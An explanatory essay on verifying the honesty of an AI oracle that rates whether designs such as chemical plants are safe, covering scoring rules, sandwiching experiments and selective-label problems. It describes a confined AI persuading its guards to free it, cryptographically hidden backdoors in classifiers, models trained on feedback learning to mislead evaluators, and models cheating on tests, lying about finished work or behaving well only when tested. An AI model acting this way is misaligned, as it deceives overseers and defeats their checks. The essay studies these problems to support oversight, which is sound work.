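# Verifying the honesty of an AI that judges whether designs are safe when nobody can check its answers

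## What the oracle is asked to do and what honesty means here

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that answers questions and takes no other action. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. One of the more useful questions to ask an oracle is whether a design is safe, such as the design of a chemical plant, a computer chip, a program, an organism or another AI. An oracle that knows more than its users might spot dangers they would never have found, but because they know less, it is hard for them to tell whether it is reporting what it knows. Developers shape AI systems largely by rewarding good answers, and rewarding honest answers seems to require somebody who can recognise them.

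Making a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at reaching its goals) safe when its goals may be flawed had turned out harder than people expected, so Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) took up oracles in *Thinking inside the box*. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons for thinking that an oracle would be easier to make safe. An oracle has no limbs or factory, so it lacks most of the physical means of escaping confinement. People would also have much less to agree on. Whoever builds an AI that acts on its own has to give it values, and libertarians, communists and religious groups would each choose different ones, but all of them could accept a description of a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. The paper uses the length of the necessary description as a rough heuristic for difficulty,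 by which a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier than a safe autonomous AI.

Confinement has an obvious weakness, because people act on what the oracle tells them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI against people who stood to win ten dollars by keeping him in, and in three of five attempts he persuaded them to let him out. A very capable oracle could also hand over brilliant technology with an undetectable defect, a "poison pill" in the companion paper's phrase. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) argues that most oracle designs give the system a motive to manipulate people through the content of its answers. A forum post, *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describes one such motive. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its predictions can raise its score by giving answers that make the world more predictable.

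An oracle that analyses designs has the opposite role in the poison-pill problem from the designer. A person or another AI has produced the design, and the oracle has to find the defect. This use depends entirely on a part of the shared description that seems unproblematic, which is that the oracle answers accurately. People may all want accurate answers and still be unable to tell whether they are getting them.

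### A design goes in, a verdict comes out

People give the oracle a complete design, which for a plant includes the drawings, the chemistry and the control software. The oracle returns a verdict on whether the design is safe, and people use it to decide whether to build the plant. The oracle doesn't operate the plant, but people can die if it wrongly calls a design safe, and a good plant goes unbuilt if it wrongly calls one dangerous.

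In an invented example, an AI has generated 1,000 designs for chemical plants, and 100 of them have a dangerous flaw. Expert reviewers study the designs and judge the oracle's verdicts, and their judgement sets the oracle's reward. The reviewers can see 70 of the flaws. The other 30 are hidden flaws, which the oracle can recognise and the reviewers cannot. If the reviewers worked alone and rejected every design in which they saw a flaw, 930 plants would be built and 30 of those would be dangerous, about one in 31. The oracle is needed to catch these 30. Nobody in the example knows how many hidden flaws there are, though the reviewers may suspect that there are more than the 70 flaws they can see.

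They lack ground truth for the 30. Ground truth is the correct answer, known independently of the oracle, against which they could score its verdict. It can be missing for quite different reasons.

Sometimes the outcome is too rare or comes too late. Suppose each flawed plant has a one-in-fifty chance of a serious accident each year. If people built all 100, about two would have an accident in the first year, and the other 98 would look just like sound plants. After ten years, about 18 would have had one. In other cases the outcome would come quickly enough, but people want to avoid causing it. For example, nobody releases an engineered organism to learn whether it spreads out of control.

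Sometimes the answer is beyond the reviewers' understanding, and most of the theory deals with this case. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a fact latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. In one of their examples, astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until a better instrument supplied the ground truth and Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. In another, a drone sends the same camera pictures and laser range measurements to an AI and a human. The human cannot interpret the laser measurements, so the AI may have much better guesses about the shapes and distances of the objects around the drone, and more laser data would not help the human.

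The reviewers in the plant case are in the drone operator's position. They have the same drawings as the oracle but do not see what follows from them. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) compare people who have to judge a far more capable AI to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The reason for the gap between the oracle and its reviewers hardly matters for designing a reward, because a reward can depend only on what the people or instruments that assign it can observe, and they cannot observe whether one of these 30 designs is flawed.

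### Honest and truthful

An honest oracle reports what it believes, whether or not it is true. A truthful one reports what is in fact true. Evans and colleagues add a term for the remaining link, "undeluded", for a system whose beliefs are true, and put all three as conditions on every statement *S*:

- Honest: if the system states *S*, it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.
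- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.

An oracle that is both honest and free from delusion is truthful. Neither property is enough by itself, so we can't tell from a false verdict whether the oracle lied or was mistaken.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest error with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside, the referee repeats their mistake. He is honest but wrong, and nobody in his position could have done better. A second referee has perfect linesmen but believes they take bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is honest too, but the fault lies in his own bad model of the situation. The oracle can make either kind of error. It might pass an unsafe plant because a supplier's data sheet overstates what a relief valve can release, or because it has misunderstood the chemistry.

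A dishonest oracle can also make true statements. It might believe that a plant will explode, say that the plant is safe, and be wrong about the explosion. A check against the facts would reward this answer. A more worrying case is a true but misleading answer. Asked about a plant whose reactor it expects to overheat, the oracle might reply that every pressure vessel meets the applicable code, which is true and which it believes. This reply even counts as honest under the formal condition of Evans and colleagues, who treat avoiding misleading truths as part of a wider and vaguer ideal they call broad truthfulness. For an oracle, a simpler remedy is to insist that it answer the question people asked. The remark about pressure vessels does not answer "How likely is a serious failure?" Insisting on an answer also deals with silence, since a system that never states anything trivially meets the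 conditions for honesty and truthfulness, whatever it believes.

Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty, partly because honesty is harder to check. Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty means comparing it with the system's beliefs, which nobody can simply look up, and it is unclear which systems have any. They also point out that if training rewards a falsehood while enforcing honesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. These are good reasons where somebody can find out what is true. Nobody can do that for the 30 hidden flaws, so truthfulness loses most of its practical advantage there, and the system could still come to believe a convenient falsehood.

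Honesty would still be enough, though, if the oracle were capable enough. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if an agent's capability is above some threshold and its observations settle the answer, its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof assumes that the agent and its questioners describe the world with the same variables, which an oracle with its own theory of chemistry might not do. In the plant case, the oracle can by stipulation recognise the hidden flaws, so if it reports them, people learn about all 30.

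For this purpose, we can attribute beliefs to an AI without a theory of machine consciousness. Evans and colleagues suggest attributing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind that behaviour. Whether anyone can do this reliably for a particular system is a hard empirical question.

### Why the verdict has to be a probability

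Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. They chose this definition because today's language models mostly make plain assertions, and they say that questions read in other ways, such as requests for the system's degree of confidence, would need other definitions. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an oracle can honestly call a design "safe" while believing that it carries a large risk of disaster. If the oracle puts that risk at 40%, it considers "safe" more likely than "dangerous", so "safe" is the honest answer. If fifty plants passed with that risk, we would expect about twenty disasters, even though every verdict was honest.

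An oracle can be honest and usually right but still useless. If it knew only that a tenth of 1,000 designs were flawed, it would honestly call every one safe and be right 900 times.

The trouble is that people should not draw the line at 50%. Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure, *B* the benefit of a plant that works and *L* the loss from one that fails. Building is worthwhile on average if

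(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, which is to say *p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a working plant does good, the limit on *p* is 1%, but a best guess of "safe" establishes only that *p* is no more than 50%. In a related point about standards for AI speech, Evans and colleagues say that a claim that is more likely true than false can still be unacceptable if the system states it too confidently.

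The oracle should state the probability itself rather than say whether the risk is below a limit such as 1%. A yes or no about one limit is meaningful, but people with different stakes need different limits, and a design at 0.9% would get the same answer as one at 0.001%. The oracle's verdict is honest if it believes the number it states. The question must also name the event and the period. With the one-in-fifty yearly chance from before, a flawed plant has a 2% risk over one year and about 55% over forty.

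Asking for numbers changes what an error looks like. If the oracle gives a plant a 40% chance of failing and the plant runs safely for decades, that doesn't make the verdict false. A mismatch can only show up across many verdicts, for instance if far more than 40% of the plants given this number failed. Numbers also give an oracle more room to influence people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" to slow down manipulation, and warns that a probability to three significant figures raises the risk, although people would then need fewer follow-up questions. A choice among three answers carries at most 1.6 bits of information, and a choice among a thousand about ten. A scale of seven risk bands would stay under three bits and would probably be enough for most decisions about whether to build.

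### How experiments imitate the missing answer

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described a difficulty in testing methods for getting honest verdicts. The test tasks should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and have ground truth so that researchers know whether the method worked. But a real task that nobody can evaluate usually has no ground truth.

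The usual way around this is to use questions whose answers are known and hide the answers from the supervisors. Samuel Bowman and colleagues turned this idea into an experiment in 2022, building on an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It is called sandwiching because the AI sits between supervisors who know less about the subject and experts who know more. The supervisors try to get good answers out of the AI without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

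Suppose junior engineers would miss 20 of the 70 flaws in the plants that senior reviewers can see. The juniors train the oracle with their own judgements, while the seniors withhold theirs. Afterwards the seniors count how many of the 20 the oracle reported. In this experiment, those 20 stand in for the 30 flaws that no human can see.

Sandwiching only works in subjects where trustworthy experts exist, so Leike prefers a method that does not need a panel of experts. Researchers deliberately damage a real answer, show an evaluator either the original or the damaged version at random, and see whether the evaluator finds the flaw, with and without an AI's help. In work on summaries that Leike described, evaluators found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model. However, people tend to plant flaws that are easy to find, and a member of Leike's audience objected that an evaluator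 might notice traces of the tampering but miss the mistake itself. Researchers also know only that the damaged version is worse than the original. An engineer who shrinks a relief valve in a drawing, for example, may not know whether the original design was safe.

Bad results from these experiments are easier to interpret than good ones. If the oracle conceals flaws from junior engineers that senior engineers can see, there is little reason to expect the seniors to fare better against an oracle that outclasses them. Success with the juniors is weaker evidence that the seniors would also succeed. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends checking a random sample of answers after the oracle has given them, and notes that this yields a good estimate of trustworthiness if people could have solved all the questions, given enough time. That estimate applies only to the pool from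 which the sample came. Some human was able to find every flaw in a sandwiching experiment, and an AI that learned from human writing may have read experts' explanations of similar flaws, whereas no expert has explained the 30.

A system that surpasses everyone might also notice the difference. Leike worries that it would understand better than its trainers which tasks they can evaluate, and would do as it liked on the rest. Such an oracle could report all 20 flaws that the seniors were withholding, because it could tell that someone might know about them, and stay silent about the 30.

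## Why people cannot simply check the verdicts

An oracle that keeps quiet about 30 flaws would do little harm if the reviewers could check its verdicts themselves. They can test the plant, study the drawings, ask the oracle to explain its verdict, or ask it about particular dangers. These checks catch many flaws, and are presumably how the reviewers find 70 of the 100. But each check misses some flaws no matter how much effort the reviewers put into it.

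### Testing

Suppose a design fails in each trial with probability *p*, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After seeing such a record, engineers want to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a good record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

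(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other systems' answers, people reviewed 25 cases in which a grader seemed to have raised a false alarm. They found no genuine false alarms. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate in such cases could still be as high as 3/25, or 12%.

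To show that a design fails less than once in a million trials, people need about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in all. For a plant, a natural trial is one year of operation. A company would need 150 plant-years without a failure to show that a design's yearly risk is below one in fifty, the risk of the flawed plants. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 plant-years, which would take 100 copies of the plant 300 years. The 1,000 designs in the example are also all different, so a good record for one would be little evidence about the others.

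Engineers avoid needing so many trials by testing parts separately. Suppose a plant explodes only if its relief valve and its automatic shutdown both fail when needed, and 3,000 clean trials of each have shown that each fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is below one in a million, and the engineers have needed only 6,000 trials. But suppose both devices depend on the same pressure line, which freezes once in 10,000 times. Then they fail together at least 100 times as often as the calculation allows. Engineers will miss this if they test each device separately with its own pressure supply.

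Some tests destroy what they measure. Engineers can burst a pressure vessel to learn its strength, but this only helps if they have other vessels just like it. Other tests, such as releasing an engineered organism, are too dangerous to run. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers have to run substitute tests and judge how far the results apply to the real situation.

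When engineers cannot run many trials, they usually rely on understanding the design. If they know why it works, they know which conditions are likely to break it and can test those. Computer-generated designs can be too hard to understand for this. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* describes wireless chips that an AI designed in hours, where people would have needed weeks. The chips were more efficient than existing ones, but their circuits looked random. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, lead researcher Kaushik Sengupta says, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a similar problem with designs from an algorithm, which it distinguishes from "AI chips". Hashemi,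 who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says in the article that he cannot explain why his student's computer-generated designs surpass what he could do himself.

Anyone with the right instruments can confirm that such chips perform well, and none of these accounts reports a hidden fault. But to claim that a chip never misbehaves under any unusual combination of temperature, voltage and nearby signals, the makers would have to know which combinations matter or try an enormous number of them. Without an explanation of why the chip works, they mostly have to try combinations, and they can use the rule of three to work out how long that would take.

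### Studying the design

The reviewers also have the complete drawings, but for one kind of design, even a very careful reading can fail to reveal everything in them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into categories. In the paper's illustration, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can easily measure the classifier's accuracy by trying it on applications that the company has not seen. A dishonest company could still build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan by altering a few unimportant digits of the application.

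The first method works for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. If some of the digits in an application form a valid signature for the rest, the check overrides the classifier and approves the loan. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the bank sees nothing unusual when it tests the classifier. To find even one application that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which most of cryptography also assumes. A bank that read the code might still notice the signature check, since this method doesn't hide it.

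The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the full description of the classifier and all its training data. It applies to neural networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random. The company draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern and then follows the agreed training procedure exactly. The bank could distinguish them from ordinary random numbers only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. A proof that the company used the right algorithm and data would not help unless the bank also checked where the random numbers came from.

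Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept, because developers normally go on training a network after its random start, and the backdoor might not survive that training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to deeper networks. It also describes a 2024 construction that applies to some language models but is far from practical.

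These theorems have very little bearing on ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging a reaction rate, because the backdoors are hard to find only because somebody used cryptography to hide them. If a plant's control software contains a trained classifier, a saboteur might tamper with it, but most of the 100 flaws in the example would have more ordinary causes.

If no efficient algorithm can find a backdoor, the oracle cannot find it either, unless it can break the cryptography or helped plant the backdoor. Such backdoors are therefore not among the 30 hidden flaws, which the oracle can recognise. An honest oracle could only estimate how likely it is that someone has planted one. People can sometimes protect themselves from a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the answers can disable a backdoor, provided people know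 roughly how much its users have to alter an input. A blast wall around a reactor similarly limits the damage from undiscovered flaws, as long as the explosion is no bigger than the builders expected.

### Asking for reasons

An explanation can cover conditions that nobody has tested. If the oracle says a plant is safe because a solvent boils off and cools the reactor before the reaction can run away, reviewers can look up the boiling point and work through the heat balance. But developers train AI systems to give answers that people approve of, so a system might learn to give convincing reasons for wrong answers.

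Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then a standard training method. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the model being trained when the predicted rating is high. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each case. In the other, it wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

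The training barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how it affected the evaluators in three set-ups, which differed in the task or in the source of the reward.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
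| Questions; general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators put in no less effort than before, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs. After the training, one model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became more tangled and harder to read, but some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

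There are now good reasons to doubt these numbers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the original study's code. They argue that these bugs prevented the model from learning to be right, so it is no surprise that it learned to be persuasive. They re-ran one of the three set-ups, which used general chatbot ratings. When they used a newer model and made small changes for realism, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the model learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed, and training appeared to make the model much more accurate. They did not re-run the programming task, but found that the code had cut off about 35% of its prompts. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead.

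So the experiment is poor evidence that RLHF normally makes models more misleading. It may still be relevant to hidden flaws, because the model in the original experiment had little chance of earning a reward by being right. An oracle that reports a hidden flaw is right, but it is in a similar position because the reviewers cannot tell.

Later measurements are mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After the training, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating, a rise of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims, and it paltered more, which means it misled people with true statements. An oracle that answers a question about overheating with a remark about pressure vessels is paltering. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety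 Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that pretend to comply with a harmful request but deliberately give a useless answer. Across six publicly available models, those trained on preferences between answers did this no more than those trained only to imitate examples, though with so few models only a large difference would have shown up.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The testers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, but the reviewers have no such knowledge about the 30 plants. If the oracle's safety argument depends on a certain by-product not speeding up the reaction, and the reviewers cannot judge whether that is true, the rest of the argument gives them no protection,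 however clear it is.

### Knowing what to ask

The checks so far assume that people know which danger they are looking for. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. Now anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home, and nobody can take the plans back once people have read them.

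The model in this story is honest. Everything it said was true, and it would have answered the question correctly if asked. A precise question can therefore leave a danger unmentioned. Asked "How likely is an explosion within forty years?", an honest oracle can give a usable number without mentioning that the plant could easily produce nerve gas.

This scenario does not seem to show that AI advice is uniquely dangerous. A human inventor might also work on the same generator for years and publish the plans without ever thinking of bombs. Companies could train inventors to look for unexpected uses and hire people to search for them, which would help, but neither inventors nor AI will foresee everything. Wentworth is concerned with what happens as AI systems get better at designing things. The more complicated the systems an AI can reason about, the less its users can be expected to see the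 consequences, so the AI itself has to look for the dangers. A commenter on his post replies that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, and that people could go on learning with AI's help. That is plausible for accidents that people survive and can study, but published bomb plans give them less opportunity to learn.

Reviewers could ask the oracle a broader question, such as "What serious harm could this design cause, including kinds we have not thought of?" An honest answer would close much of the gap, but the reviewers would not know whether its list of dangers was complete. In *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant shows how such a list grows. After someone specifies a limit on radiation from a fusion reactor, the participant asks about toxic chemicals,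 waste heat, magnets that disturb nearby electronics, and stray nanobots. Another participant suggests dividing the work into small tasks and having people check each one. That would make many checks easier, but people would still have to think of the dangers that arise between the parts, such as the frozen pressure line that disables two safety devices at once.

### Combining the answers

Even if the reviewers ask about every danger and get an answer to each, they still have to combine the answers into an overall judgment. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this step for the case where the design is another AI. They imagine AI systems researching whether a more advanced successor is safe. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). This is the kind of verdict people would want from an oracle.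 Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the systems doing the research tries to sabotage it.

Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks do not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to define what a bus looks like. Supervision is harder when human judgement is systematically flawed, as it is when people try to infer from laboratory results how an AI will behave in the world. Even scientists do such tasks badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas and being wrong did little harm, but people who wrongly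 approve a dangerous AI may not get another chance.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the others. If an oracle missed all 100 flaws in the plants, and training taught it to report the 70 that reviewers can see, it would still miss 30, and the reviewers would not notice any of them. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. The systems may also rely on concepts that people cannot follow, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

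These are arguments rather than measurements, and some are stronger than others. A strange mistake can be obvious, and reviewers could learn to look for a kind of mistake after seeing a few examples. The argument about training is harder to answer, because any process that corrects only the errors people notice will leave the rest in place, whatever they look like.

The last reason is that AI systems that share training data and methods are likely to share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues show how this can spoil an assessment even if every study in it is sound. They imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that an AI is not scheming. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but all ten may fail at once if they rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is wrong.

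Some numbers show how much this can matter. Take a plant design with a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and ten studies that each look for it. A sound design always passes, and a flawed one has a 50% chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent, a flawed design passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. After ten passes, the chance that the design is flawed is

(0.1 × 1/1,024) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.0001,

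or about one in 9,200. Now suppose that all ten studies use the same table of reaction rates, that there is a 20% chance that the table is wrong, and that with a wrong table every design passes. A flawed design then passes all ten with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/1,024, or about 0.2. After ten passes, the chance of a flaw is about 0.02 / 0.92, which is 2.2%, or one in 46. The risk is 200 times higher than it seemed, although nobody has made a mistake in any of the studies beyond trusting the table. Ten more studies with the same table would leave it at about 2.2%. Someone who believed all twenty to be independent would put it at about one in nine million.

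To get this right, the reviewers have to know what the studies share and how likely the shared part is to be wrong. Some links, such as a common method, are easy to find, but others are not. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI pick out a few key papers so that people have fewer links to think about, but they would then depend on the AI's judgement about which papers matter.

### Where checking is easier than designing

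A general objection is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. If the same were true of plant designs, people could check an oracle's work without being as clever as the oracle.

People can check many properties of a design themselves. If the designer says that a plant makes fifty tonnes of product a day, they can run the plant and weigh the product. They can also calculate whether a vessel's walls are thick enough for its rated pressure. Claims like these are easy to check because one demonstration or calculation settles them. Some claims of danger are similar. If the AI judge calls a plant dangerous and describes the sequence of events that would make it explode, reviewers can try to reproduce that sequence in a simulation or on a small scale in a laboratory.

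A design is safe only if no such sequence exists, and a demonstration cannot prove that. A plant with 40 valves, each either open or shut, has about 1.1 trillion combinations of valve settings. A computer that simulated a thousand of them every second would need about 35 years. This leaves out the order and timing of the changes, and the simulation would include only the chemistry its programmers knew about. Engineers do not normally check every combination, because they understand the plant well enough to dismiss most of them. But a design can work well even if its makers do not understand it in that way, as the chip designers found.

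The objection fails most clearly for the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues. In their scenario, a dishonest company can plant a backdoor with little effort, and nobody without the key can find it in any reasonable time, so checking is much harder than creating. The objection also fails for harms nobody has thought to ask about, since people cannot check a design against a requirement they have not stated. And it fails when the design is an AI that can tell a test from real use, because even a very long series of good results would show only how it behaves when tested.

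The reviewers can therefore catch a false report of a flaw more easily than a false assurance of safety. If the oracle invents a flaw, they can ask for the sequence of events and may find that it doesn't work. They may also be able to confirm some real flaws this way once the oracle has pointed them out, though not those that depend on chemistry they don't understand. But if the oracle calls one of the 30 flawed plants safe, it gives them no sequence to examine, and they may have no sign that anything is wrong until the plant has an accident.

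## Rewarding the oracle by what happens to the designs

People who cannot judge the oracle's verdict on a chemical plant can still build the plant, wait, and reward the oracle according to whether the plant fails. They don't need to know chemistry to see an explosion. But they need a formula that turns the oracle's stated probability of failure and the outcome into a reward, and an obvious formula can reward dishonesty. Suppose the reward equals the probability the oracle gave to whatever happened. If the oracle believes that a plant has a 40% risk of failure but states a risk of *q*, its expected reward is 0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), or 0.6 − 0.2*q*. That is highest at *q* = 0, so the oracle maximizes its expected reward by calling the plant perfectly safe.

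### Scoring a stated probability

A proper scoring rule avoids this. It is a payment for a stated probability, set so that stating the probability you believe gives an expected payment at least as high as stating any other. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat payment of $5 meets this definition, because every report earns the same. A useful rule has to be strictly proper, which means that every other report has a lower expected payment than the honest one.

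The Brier score is the simplest such rule. Let *p* be the risk the oracle believes in and *q* the risk it states. It pays a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if the plant fails and *q*² if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The oracle's choice of *q* doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only if *q* = *p*. Any other answer worsens its expected score by the square of the difference between *q* and *p*.

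The logarithmic rule pays ln *q* if the plant fails and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The expected payment is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), and its slope in *q* is

*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The payment therefore rises until *q* reaches *p* and falls afterwards, which again makes honesty the best answer.

Both rules give only a weak incentive when the disaster is rare. If the true risk is 0.001 and the oracle states 0, its expected Brier penalty rises by 0.001², or 0.000001. The logarithmic rule is stricter. Stating 0.000001, a thousandth of the true risk, raises the expected penalty by about 0.006 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and stating exactly 0 makes it infinite.

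Developers can't train a system with infinite penalties, so they may put a floor under the probability before taking the logarithm. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that a floor of 0.001 makes the rule improper. When the oracle estimates a risk at or below the floor, it gets the same penalty after a failure whether it reports that estimate or 0, and reporting 0 scores slightly better if there is no failure. The floor therefore removes the incentive to report very small risks honestly, which is where the logarithmic rule was supposed to be better.

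Another weakness of the logarithmic rule is that it can favor an answer the oracle knows is wrong when people also reward correct answers. Suppose they ask which part of the plant will fail first, and give one point for the right part plus the logarithmic score for the oracle's stated confidence in its answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 on average, or −0.19. An answer the oracle knows is wrong, stated with zero confidence, scores 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes this problem and shows that the Brier score does not have it.

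Larger payments would not help much with rare disasters, because they also increase the effect of luck. If 1,000 independent designs each have a 0.001 risk of failure, there is a 37% chance that none fails. When none fails, an oracle that stated a risk of 0.000001 every time earns more than an honest one under either rule, however large the payments are.

### Verdicts that prevent their own test

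So far we have assumed that people learn whether a design is safe, whatever the oracle says about it. But people don't build a design that the oracle calls unsafe, so they never find out whether it would have failed.

Suppose people build a plant only if the oracle states a risk below 1%. The oracle gets one point minus the Brier penalty for each plant they build, and nothing for a design they reject. If it honestly reports a 40% risk, it gets nothing. If it states just under 1% instead, people build the plant and its expected score is about 0.61 points. If people remove the point and keep only the penalty, the oracle does best by calling every design dangerous, because it is never penalized for a rejected design.

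Outcomes can correct the oracle only when it wrongly calls a design safe, and only after accidents have happened. If it calls the 30 plants with hidden flaws safe, people build them. Each has a one-in-fifty chance of an accident per year, so we can expect five or six to have one within ten years, and those accidents count against the oracle. If it calls a sound plant dangerous, nobody builds the plant, so nothing exposes the mistake.

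Researchers who study learning call a version of this problem apple tasting. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner finds out an item's true label only if it predicts "yes" and so "eats" the item. Lenders have the same difficulty, because they learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of how badly a model can do if the lender trains it only on accepted applicants. Every applicant in the example would repay, but nine in ten belong to a group that the model rejects. The model has one adjustable number, which makes it more confident about one group and less confident about the other. Training on everybody would leave the model neutral, but training on only the accepted tenth makes it as pessimistic about the rejected group as its settings allow.

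Their remedy is to put bounds on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against the worst case within them. In lending simulations, this did nearly as well as training with every outcome known. But the bounds must be narrow enough to be informative, and for a plant whose chemistry nobody understands, the only safe bounds might be 0 and 100%.

In medicine, the outcomes that matter most can be missing. Doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn or they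 had other fatal complications. Some earlier work counted such patients as unable to recover, which produced models that mostly learned to predict when doctors withdraw life support. If people likewise counted every rejected design as dangerous, the oracle would learn to predict which designs are rejected.

### Building some rejected designs

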